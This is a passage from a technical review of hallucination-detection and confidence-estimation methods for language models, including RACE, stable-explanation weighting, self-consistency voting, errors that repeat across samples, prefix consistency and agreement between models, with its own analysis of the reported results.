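|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation signal, full traces | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.656 | 0.581 | 0.663 |
| Explanation signal, shortened traces | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
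| Answer uncertainty | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.742 | 0.782 |
| All except the explanation signal | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| All except answer uncertainty | 0.754 | 0.778 | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| All four signals | 0.776 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.810 |

The explanation signal from shortened traces did slightly better than answer uncertainty for every model. Removing the explanation signal from the full score lowered the AUROC by 0.020 to 0.033, while removing answer uncertainty lowered it by 0.002 to 0.022. HotpotQA has 7,405 questions, so the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.006, and the drops from removing the explanation signal are unlikely to be noise.

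Some of that gain may come from the answers rather than the reasons. The shortened traces include the answer, and the explanation signal may compare answers better than the embeddings used for answer uncertainty do. The simplest check would be to delete the final step and recompute the signal.

SelfCheckGPT, which applied the same classifier to the answers alone, scored 0.69 to 0.75 on HotpotQA, which is 0.05 to 0.095 below the explanation signal for each model. The classifier alone therefore doesn't explain the signal's performance. The intermediate steps may have helped, or answers written as full sentences, such as "Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood are of the same nationality", may simply have been easier for the classifier to compare than shorter ones such as "Yes".

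The attention weights made much less difference. Giving every step the same weight lowered the full score by only 0.002 to 0.006. The alignment signal scored 0.67 to 0.69 by itself. Coherence, which measures the share of entities lost in shortening, scored 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

All of these figures concern whether the final answer is right. Wang and colleagues present RACE as a way to find flawed reasoning behind answers that look correct. In their example, three of four outputs mention New York City but reach it through different and often false claims. Their experiments can't test this use, because the judge still labels a right answer correct when its reasoning is false, and a high RACE score then counts as a mistake.

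### Why full traces do worse

With the full traces, the explanation signal scored only 0.58 to 0.66 on HotpotQA. Adding it to answer uncertainty lowered the AUROC in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, by as much as 0.157. Simply splitting long traces into paragraphs and running a classifier on them could therefore produce a less useful score than ignoring the reasoning.

The missing neutral label probably explains some of this. A long trace contains many side remarks that its resamples are unlikely to repeat, and each one adds noise. Traces also contain ideas that the model later abandons. If a resample starts with 17 − 11 and later changes it to 17 + 11, it both contradicts and supports A3. Some full traces may also exceed the classifier's maximum input length.

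Whether shortening a trace helps error detection depends on which steps are removed. When Fang and colleagues deleted steps at random, all four error detectors they tested got worse, but all four improved when they deleted the steps their method identified as irrelevant or repetitive. The method learns from how strongly the final answer attends to each step, so this result supports the idea behind RACE's weights. The weights may add little in RACE because the extractor has already removed most of the unimportant steps.

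The choice of extractor can also determine whether the reasoning traces help. On NQ-Open, Wang and colleagues replaced their trained extractor with the original Llama model, using the same instructions, and its summaries were about four times as long. For four of the five models tested, the AUROC fell by only 0.003 to 0.010, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the training. For QwQ-32B, it fell from 0.76 to 0.71, which is below the 0.72 that answer uncertainty achieves alone.

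RACE therefore measures the consistency of summaries. If one model scores better than another, its reasoning may be more stable, or the extractor may just be better at summarizing reasoning written in its style. Comparing the extractor's summaries with human ones, separately for each model, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Time and error rates

On 100 questions from NQ-Open, the smaller DeepSeek-distilled Llama model took an average of 31 seconds to generate a single response and 43 seconds to generate the main response and its resamples. Extraction added 2.1 seconds and scoring added 0.8, for a total increase of 49 percent. Using the full traces would have taken slightly longer because the classifier would have had more text to process. The increase is modest because the GPU generates the responses in parallel. The model still generates about six times as much text, so costs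 would rise much more for a user who pays by the token.

RACE's output is a sum of quantities on different scales, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Even when the AUROC is good, a user can't work out from it alone how many of the accepted answers will be wrong. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.80, and a user sets the acceptance threshold to keep half of the right answers. About 12 percent of the wrong answers will also pass. With this AUROC and threshold, about 6 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong if the model gets 20 percent of questions wrong, and about 26 percent will be wrong if it gets 60 percent wrong.

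### Later comparisons

Several later papers used RACE as a baseline, including on math and programming questions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, and Fang and colleagues each tested it on four question sets with two models. RACE did better than semantic entropy in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This supports the original finding that RACE improves on answer-only methods, but doesn't show which of its four signals is responsible.

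The size of RACE's advantage is much less certain. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.68 for RACE, while Fang and colleagues report 0.81. Both test sets contained about 200 questions. If around half of the answers were right, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.035, so chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

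The gap is even larger for the distilled Llama model on TriviaQA, where the original paper by Wang and colleagues reports 0.82 and Zhang and colleagues report 0.50, no better than guessing. But eight of the nine existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the same model and questions. Something about the setup probably affected nearly all of them, so this result is weak evidence against RACE in particular.

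Both papers propose methods that read the model's internal activations, need only one response per question, and usually beat RACE. Fang and colleagues report that their method processed the TruthfulQA test set in 49 seconds, after 681 seconds of training, while RACE took 1,507 seconds. But without any labeled answers, their method scored 0.734 for Qwen3-8B on questions that combine several facts, slightly below RACE's 0.746. RACE's extractor was trained on similar questions. *HalluGuard* (2026) also includes RACE among its baselines, but when Fang and colleagues tested both, RACE did better than HalluGuard in all eight combinations of model and question set.

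Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested whether RACE and similar methods respond to the reasoning or just to the final answer. They used five models and four sets of questions on object tracking, science, math and causal claims, with ten samples per question. In one version of the responses, they replaced every final answer with the correct one, and in another they deleted the lines that stated the answer. They left the rest of the reasoning and each response's original label unchanged, so a method that judges the reasoning should still be able to identify the responses that had been wrong.

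RACE's AUROC averaged 0.53 over the 20 combinations when every final answer was correct, and 0.60 when the announcements were removed. Results varied widely. For Google's Gemma-3-27B on graduate-level science questions, the AUROC was 0.24 with correct final answers and 0.59 with the announcements removed. Zollicoffer and colleagues also revealed the responses to the science questions one step at a time and found that RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared.

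The test with replaced answers is partly unfair to RACE, whose extractor uses the answer to decide which steps to keep. If a trace reaches 6 and its answer is replaced with 28, the extractor has to find steps that lead to 28, and there may not be any. A poor result could mean that the edit disrupted the extraction, not that the original reasoning contained no useful information.

Deleting the final-answer announcements avoids that mismatch, and RACE then averaged 0.70 on math but only 0.52 on the science questions. Even the math result may partly reflect agreement between answers, because a solution can state the answer before the final announcement. For example, deleting "Final Answer: 28" from a solution to a problem about peaches still leaves "Steven has 17 + 11 = 28".

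## Weighting each explanation by whether the question supports it

RACE and the scores before it compare explanations with each other. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, instead ask the model whether the question supports each explanation and give more weight to those that pass. Their confidence scores ranked answers well on two older models, but the entailment weights contributed little to that result.

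### Computing the confidence score

The method works on multiple-choice questions and uses the same model throughout:

1. The model writes N explanations, each followed by an answer. The program keeps the explanations and discards the answers.
2. For each explanation e_n, the model gives a probability ρ_n that the question entails it.
3. The program divides each ρ_n by the sum of all of them, which gives weights that add up to one.
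4. The model reads the question again with each explanation attached, and the program records the probability of each option.
5. The confidence in an option a is the weighted average of those probabilities:

p(a | q) = Σ_n (ρ_n / Σ_m ρ_m) · p(a | q, e_n)

Suppose the peach problem offers 28 and 6 as options, and the model writes explanations A, B and C from the earlier comparison of matching rules. The probabilities in this example are invented.

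| Explanation | Entailment probability | Weight | Probability of 28 | Probability of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (adds 11 to 17) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B (subtracts 11 from 17) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C (works back from Steven's peaches) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The confidence in 28 is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90, or 0.80. Equal weights would give 0.65 and a simple vote 0.67, both lower because they give B more weight.

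The confidence in an answer depends only on the ratios between the entailment probabilities. If the model had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.03 and 0.08, the confidence in 28 would still be 0.80, even though such low probabilities indicate that all three explanations are poorly supported.

### What "stable" means here

So far, stability has meant that a model gives the same reasons when asked again. Becker and Soatto call an explanation stable if it is plausible given the question and makes the model settle on one answer. Their score therefore measures whether explanations lead to the same answer, rather than whether they give the same reasons. A and C have a CoTA of only 0.40, but the score counts them together because both lead to 28. B lowers the confidence even though it shares two of its three sentences with A.

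The "cycles" in the title come from a loop that the paper describes in an appendix. The model writes an explanation for an answer, reads that explanation, and answers again. An answer is stable if the loop keeps producing it. The algorithm doesn't run this loop, since it draws each explanation from the question alone and reads the resulting answer once.

Entailment is also an awkward test for many questions. The peach problem contains the facts its explanation needs, but a question about which object has a long, sharp blade contains almost none. A judge must supply the missing facts from its own knowledge, so asking whether the question entails the explanation is close to asking whether the explanation is true. The test also favors uninformative explanations. "Jake has 17 peaches" follows almost certainly from the question, but a model given only that sentence as an explanation would answer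 much as it would with no explanation.

### Why likely explanations aren't always right

A simpler weight would be the likelihood of the explanation, meaning how probable the model found its own words. The usual version averages the log-probability of the t tokens in the text:

LL = (1/t) Σ_i log P(x_i | prompt, x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Becker and Soatto argue that weighting explanations by their likelihood rewards well-written text whether or not it makes sense. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 justify both correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. The explanations for correct answers had a slightly higher average likelihood, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Entailment probability separated them better, because the explanations for incorrect answers included a distinct tail with low values.

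That comparison used explanations written for assigned answers. An argument for an assigned wrong answer may be visibly strained, but a confidence score has to detect wrong answers that the model chose itself, and the arguments for those may not look strained.

The researchers also tried asking the model whether an explanation was the most likely one, and whether it completely described the question. Neither prompt separated the two groups. But the plots for these prompts use exam-style questions from the MMLU collection, so the questions, rather than the prompt wording, may explain the difference.

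Likelihood still affects the final score because the explanations are sampled from the model, so likely ones appear more often. The method also can't give weight to a better explanation that the model never produced. Becker and Soatto suggest using the entailment probability to accept or reject samples as they arrive, which would improve the selection but require more samples.

### Results on five question sets

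The tests covered CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, medical exam questions (MedQA), and the professional law and conceptual physics parts of MMLU. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023. Scores based on several explanations or guesses used five, and all the scores rated the model's default answer, generated at a temperature of zero. One version of the method simply asked for an explanation, and the other told the model to think step by step.

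The four baselines were the probability of the answer's token, the model's stated confidence, its stated confidence in each of five guesses, and the agreement among answers from five chain-of-thought samples. The table gives averages over the five question sets.

| Score | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, GPT-4 | Risk-coverage, GPT-3.5 | Risk-coverage, GPT-4 | Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | Calibration error, GPT-4 |
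|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.876 | 0.266 | 0.144 |
| Five guesses | 0.619 | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.886 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Token probability | 0.742 | 0.797 | 0.755 | 0.908 | 0.304 | 0.144 |
| Answer agreement | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.761 | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.137 |
| Stable explanations, simple | 0.800 | 0.859 | 0.784 | 0.934 | 0.189 | 0.139 |
| Stable explanations, step by step | 0.802 | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.928 | 0.176 | 0.138 |

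The risk-coverage figure measures how accurate the answers are when a user keeps only the most confident ones. If four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the accuracy of the top one, two, three and four is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and the figure is the average of these, 0.85. Higher is better, although many papers plot the error rate, where lower is better. A useless confidence score gets the model's overall accuracy, which averaged 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and 0.81 for GPT-4, so the two models' figures aren't directly comparable.

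For GPT-3.5, the gain in AUROC over answer agreement is at most 0.013. The standard error is about 0.03 for a set of 250 questions and about 0.012 for the average over five sets, so the gain could easily be noise. Both versions did worse than answer agreement on physics and worse than token probability on CommonsenseQA.

For GPT-4, the average gain of nearly 0.06 is probably real, but the results for single question sets are less reliable because each set had only 100 questions, and GPT-4 got about eight of the physics questions wrong. The paper reports an improvement on every set, but for AUROC this is true only if the better of the two versions is chosen for each set. The simple version scored lower than answer agreement on medicine and physics, and the step-by-step version scored lower on law.

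On the medical questions, all of GPT-4's answers in the more confident half were correct, but there were only about 50 of them, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

Calibration didn't improve. The calibration measure sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For GPT-3.5, answer agreement had a smaller gap than either version of the method, and for GPT-4 all six scores were about equal. On the law questions, GPT-4's confidence under the method differed from its accuracy by 26 to 31 percentage points on average.

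Becker and Soatto discount this measure because it depends on the choice of bins and because calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. The second objection also applies to ranking, since the method's AUROC with GPT-4 ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across question sets and versions.

They also reimplemented Think Twice Before Assure, which has the model argue for different answers before it states its confidence. It was worse than stable explanations at ranking GPT-3.5's answers on all five sets, but better calibrated on four.

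### How much the weights add

The paper tests the method's parts by removing them one at a time for GPT-3.5. Weighting explanations by entailment instead of equally raised the average AUROC from 0.805 to 0.811. This small gain is doubtful because the full method's figures for law match the step-by-step version, while those for the other four datasets match the simple one. Without law, the gain is 0.003. The weights raised the risk-coverage figure more, by 0.016 on average, mostly because of the medical questions.

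The results were less favorable in the other half of the test, where the program weighted ordinary sampled answers by entailment and didn't use the probabilities of the options. The average AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.789 for an unweighted vote. The weights lowered the score on four of the five sets and raised it only on TruthfulQA, from 0.805 to 0.818.

Most of the method's advantage over voting therefore seems to come from its fourth step. A vote among five samples can take only six values, and it counts an explanation the same whether the model then gives two options similar probabilities or strongly favors one. Recording the full probabilities preserves that difference.

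The average AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.766 when GPT-3.5 gave its answer before its explanation rather than after it. An explanation written to justify an answer already given is apparently less useful for judging whether that answer is right.

### Later comparisons

The full method seems to lack independent tests. Wang and Zhang leave it out of their 2026 survey and benchmark. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) also scores answers by their sampled explanations, but doesn't include the method among its baselines.

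Later studies have tested a simpler form of self-judgment called P(True), in which the model says whether its own answer is correct and the score is the probability of "true". This judges the answer and not the explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about the entailment step. The results vary widely:

- With two small open models on math, science and logic questions, Zhang and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.65, against 0.70 to 0.80 for answer agreement.
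- On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports 0.51 to 0.61 across three models.
- With GPT-4.1, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-judgment beat semantic entropy on three of four question sets, by as much as 0.895 to 0.625 on science questions. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it lost by 0.632 to 0.754.
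- On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found weak correlations with correctness for both self-judgment (0.19) and answer agreement (0.31), with wide margins of error.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) instead weights each sampled answer by the model's confidence in the whole response, measured by P(True), a rating the model states, or the likelihood of the text.

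Comparing the explanations with each other may work better. The strongest method in *All Roads Lead to Rome* merges steps that mean the same thing and weights each merged step by the number of steps merged into it. It multiplies the weights along each path from the question to an answer. An answer's confidence is the sum of the products for its paths, divided by the sum for all answers. Suppose five explanations of the peach problem restate the same two facts, and then three add and two subtract. The path to 28 scores 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 and the path to 6 scores 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, so the confidence in 28 is 0.60, the same as in a vote. The restated facts cancel out because both paths include them, whereas in CoTA they inflate the score.

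This method beat answer agreement by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC in all six combinations of model and question set. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties in the vote, but it is evidence that the steps contain information that the answers alone don't.

### When the model judges its own explanations

In the stable explanations method, the same model writes an explanation, judges it, and then answers from it. Suppose a question asks what happens to people who often crack their knuckles, and the model has learned the common misconception that they get arthritis. It will probably write explanations that mention arthritis, judge them well supported, and choose arthritis after reading them. All three steps rely on the same misconception, so they are not independent checks.

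The simple version of the method had its highest AUROC on TruthfulQA for both models, at 0.853 and 0.948, even though that dataset should expose this problem. The entailment check doesn't explain these scores, since weighting the explanations equally gave GPT-3.5 a slightly higher AUROC of 0.859. A more likely reason is that the models were unsure about many of these misconceptions, so different explanations led to different answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on misconceptions that a model holds firmly.

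Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, found self-judgment less reliable on TruthfulQA than on science questions. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using self-judgment instead of a score based on the answer's likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on the science questions, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA. For a small DeepSeek model, the same change lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.614 to 0.494.

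The broadest evidence on this worry comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open models on solving problems and checking solutions. It measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct. If 60 percent of all solutions are correct and 75 percent of accepted solutions are correct, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other model families. A model accepted another's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike.

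Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on math and logic than on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, but checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Four of the five question sets that Becker and Soatto used depend heavily on factual knowledge.

These findings suggest using an entailment judge from a different model family, which Becker and Soatto didn't try. But a better judge can't help much if the formula stays the same. If all five explanations support the answer arthritis and each gives it a probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.95 whatever the weights are. Even if the judge gave every explanation an entailment probability of 0.1, dividing by the sum would make each weight 0.2. These low probabilities would affect the score only if the formula also used them before the division, for example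 by multiplying the confidence by their average.

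## Wrong answers repeated across samples

A model can repeat a misconception, such as the belief that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, in every sample. On other questions, agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers. How much to trust a repeated answer depends on how often the model is wrong and how often it repeats its mistakes.

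### From agreement to the chance of being right

Bayes' rule combines these two quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after seeing high agreement = odds before × P(high agreement | right) / P(high agreement | wrong)

Suppose 90 percent of a model's correct answers and 50 percent of its wrong answers show high agreement. High agreement then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the model gets 80 percent of a set of easy questions right, the odds rise from 4 to 7.2, and a high-agreement answer is right 88 percent of the time. If it gets 40 percent of a harder set right, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.2, and a high-agreement answer is right 55 percent of the time. A user who learned to trust high agreement on the easy questions would then be misled by almost half of the high-agreement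 answers on the harder ones.

High agreement is a better sign of correctness for some models and prompts than for others. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4.1-mini reached at least 80 percent agreement in 59 percent of cases, and 72 percent of those majority answers were right. The larger GPT-4.1, without that instruction, did so in 77 percent of cases, but only 52 percent of those answers were right. Its majority answer was right 48 percent of the time overall, so high agreement barely raised the chance that an answer was right.

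More accurate models also repeat their mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer 800 finance questions, each in its original form and in three altered versions, for example with the options reordered or the text reworded. High agreement meant a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

The middle columns of this table follow from the figures in the two papers.

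| Model and questions | Right overall | High agreement among right answers | High agreement among wrong answers | Multiplier | Right when agreement is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step, GPQA | 58% | 73% | 39% | 1.9 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 83% | 71% | 1.2 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 93% | 60% | 1.5 | 94% |

The high-agreement finance answers were right 94 percent of the time, mainly because the models got 91 percent right overall. Keeping only those answers would cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent, but 60 percent of the errors would remain. That share was 48 percent on an entry-level exam for financial analysts and 83 percent on a set that required calculations from financial tables.

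Zhang and colleagues report that raising the threshold hardly reduces the number of consistent errors, and they conclude that the problem is structural. Their scoring formula explains much of this result. With four answers, the score is 1 if all agree and drops to 0.59 if one differs. No scores in between are possible, so every threshold in that range requires four identical answers.

Agreement can be even less useful for weak models on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models. In the group with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6 percent for Llama-3-8B. Llama's accuracy was lower in this group than in the group with the lowest agreement, although the highest-agreement group had few questions.

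Voting also lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama. For example, if the correct option has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.6, a vote among 64 samples is almost never right. Average accuracy still rose from 34 to 37 percent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 percent for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed many smaller losses.

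### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and used an entailment classifier to check whether the answers entailed each other. They called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if all 16 answers matched, and inconsistent otherwise.

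Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which agreement between answers can't reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The counts depend on the temperature. Suppose a single token determines the answer and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.8. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would contain the error 4 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the token's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 would contain the error 40 percent of the time. The same uncertainty can therefore produce an error that appears in every sample or in only some of them.

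Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models. They built one test set from correct answers and self-consistent errors, and another from correct answers and the same number of inconsistent errors. The table shows the AUROCs, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
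| P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize errors from a model's internal activations. The figures here are for probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

Semantic entropy does worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, but this is almost inevitable because the test selects errors with entropy near zero. That is the best possible score, so a correct answer can tie with these errors but not score better. If 70 percent of the correct answers are also unanimous and the rest vary, the AUROC is half of 0.7, or 0.35. The drop for the other detectors is more informative because the selection doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that when a model repeats an error, its token probabilities,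 its judgment of its own answer and its activations also look more like those for correct answers.

The second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6 percent led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. The *cross-model probe* uses this in three steps:

1. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer.
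2. A separate probe, trained on the second model's activations, estimates the chance of an error.
3. The program takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with weights chosen on validation data.

Much of the benefit may come from using a larger model. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. But combining Qwen's probe with one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, still raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, so size isn't the whole explanation. The method needs labeled answers for training and access to the second model's activations, but no further samples.

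### Switching reasoning on and off

Tan and colleagues leave open why models repeat errors, and the models they tested predate most reasoning models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) examined whether reasoning makes the problem worse. Althoubi tested 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, which doesn't change the model's weights. This avoids the differences in training and size that usually exist between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. The study also included four other models for comparison. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, it covers eight models, each sampled eight times on each of 1,171 problems, for a total of 74,944 samples.

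The main measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is how many of them are a. If five samples get the peach problem wrong, four answering 6 and one answering 187, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions. The median increase in C was 0.13. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also prevents many errors, so the two averages cover different problems, and those still answered wrongly with reasoning on are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where each mode gave at least two wrong answers. C still rose in all nine comparisons with enough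 problems, by a median of 0.12. This is good evidence for Qwen3, but the comparisons cover only two closely related models, so they don't show that every reasoning model behaves this way.

Althoubi presents this as the missing explanation for Bahuguna's results. But it can't explain why the two models Bahuguna tested gave wrong answers that agreed, because neither is a reasoning model.

Reasoning also raises accuracy, which counteracts the effect of the remaining errors being more similar. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37 percent to 14 percent. Voting can fix few errors outside that group, so the greater similarity had little visible effect on overall accuracy.

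Under the odds formula, agreement can become less informative even as high-agreement answers become more reliable. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 60 to 85 percent and the share of wrong answers with high agreement from 40 to 60 percent, while 90 percent of correct answers have high agreement in both cases. The multiplier falls from 2.25 to 1.5, but the chance that a high-agreement answer is right rises from 77 to 89 percent. Althoubi's AUROCs for agreement are consistent with agreement being less informative when reasoning is on. For the smaller Qwen3 model, they were 0.95 on MATH-500 with reasoning off and 0.92 with it on, and 0.87 and 0.81 on the other questions.

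Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples in which the model seems confident, including weights based on token probabilities, response length and the model's check of its own answer. Across eight models and five sets of questions, none of the 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Only five had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

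The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5 percent of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56 percent of the time, but they differed too rarely for this to matter. With eight samples, moderate weights can seldom overturn a majority. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from more samples, or from a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Regenerating the end of an explanation

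Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found such a signal. Their method resamples from partway through an explanation instead of starting again from the question:

1. The model writes an explanation and an answer.
2. The program keeps the first 75 percent of the text and deletes the rest.
3. The model continues from the cut and gives a new answer.
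4. An answer that appears both times gets more weight in the vote than one that appears once.

In tests of five reasoning models on four sets of math and science questions, correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, correct answers reappeared 66 percent of the time on olympiad-level science questions, and wrong ones 22 percent. On the AIME 2025 math competition, the figures were 96 and 62 percent. The smallest gap was for Nemotron2-9B on the science questions, at 45 and 38 percent.

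Plain agreement measures how often the model reaches a given answer when it starts from the question, while *prefix consistency* measures how reliably a particular line of reasoning leads to its answer. The two can differ because a model may rarely find the right method but almost always finish correctly once it has.

Suppose the model answers 28 in four of ten runs of the peach problem and 6 in the other six, so a plain vote picks 6. The model then continues each explanation from where it was cut off, and it reaches the same answer again 80 percent of the time for 28 and 30 percent of the time for 6. On average, 3.2 explanations lead to 28 again and 1.8 lead to 6 again. A continuation that switches answers gives both answers an equal partial vote, which leaves the margin unchanged, so the weighted vote favors 28.

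More generally, let r_C be the chance that a correct answer reappears and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. If only two answers are possible, the weighted vote settles on the correct one, given enough samples, when the share of first answers that are correct exceeds

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the requirement is 27 percent, whereas a plain vote needs more than 50 percent. If the rates are equal, both methods need more than 50 percent, so the extra sampling doesn't help.

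Iwase and colleagues don't explain why correct answers reappear more often. One possible reason is where the mistakes occur. When the model continues from the cut, it can avoid a mistake it originally made after that point, but an earlier mistake stays in the text and will often lead to the same wrong answer. The method would then be better at finding late mistakes than misconceptions that shape the explanation from the start.

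In 15 of the 20 combinations, the method ranked a problem's correct samples above its wrong ones better than the alternatives did. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across all 20. To come close to the plain vote's best accuracy, the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than the plain vote did across the combinations. These votes used pools of 64 or 128 initial samples per problem, which may help explain why weighting succeeded here and failed in Althoubi's tests with eight.

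The AUROCs cover only problems with at least one correct and one wrong sample. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the vote can't select the correct one unless a continuation produces it. Prefix consistency can correct a misleading majority, but these results don't show that it can detect the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Prefix consistency also requires a reasoning trace that the user can cut and continue, which many commercial models don't provide.

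Early answering interrupts the model's reasoning and asks for an answer at that point, instead of letting the model finish. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which repeated requests partway through a trace produced the same wrong answer. Two annotators judged that the model had settled on that answer in only 25 percent of the cases, had not yet reached a conclusion in 57 percent, and had given the answer because of the request's format in 19 percent. Agreement among early answers can therefore result from interrupting the model.

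### Agreement between different models

Different models often make errors on the same questions, so comparing their answers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 4,264 test items, and both models were wrong on 282. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45. Some overlap is unavoidable because some questions are harder than others.

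Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of judges on entailment itself. Nine language models from seven companies labeled 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority of 100 human labels for each pair. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Its majority label was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge.

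All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label matched the human majority for 91 percent of them. Independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong label. However, Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the mismatches may be defensible readings. For ordinary pairs, a unanimous panel is probably right more than 91 percent of the time. But using nine judges to match sentences would still improve an agreement score's accuracy much less than the number of judges suggests.

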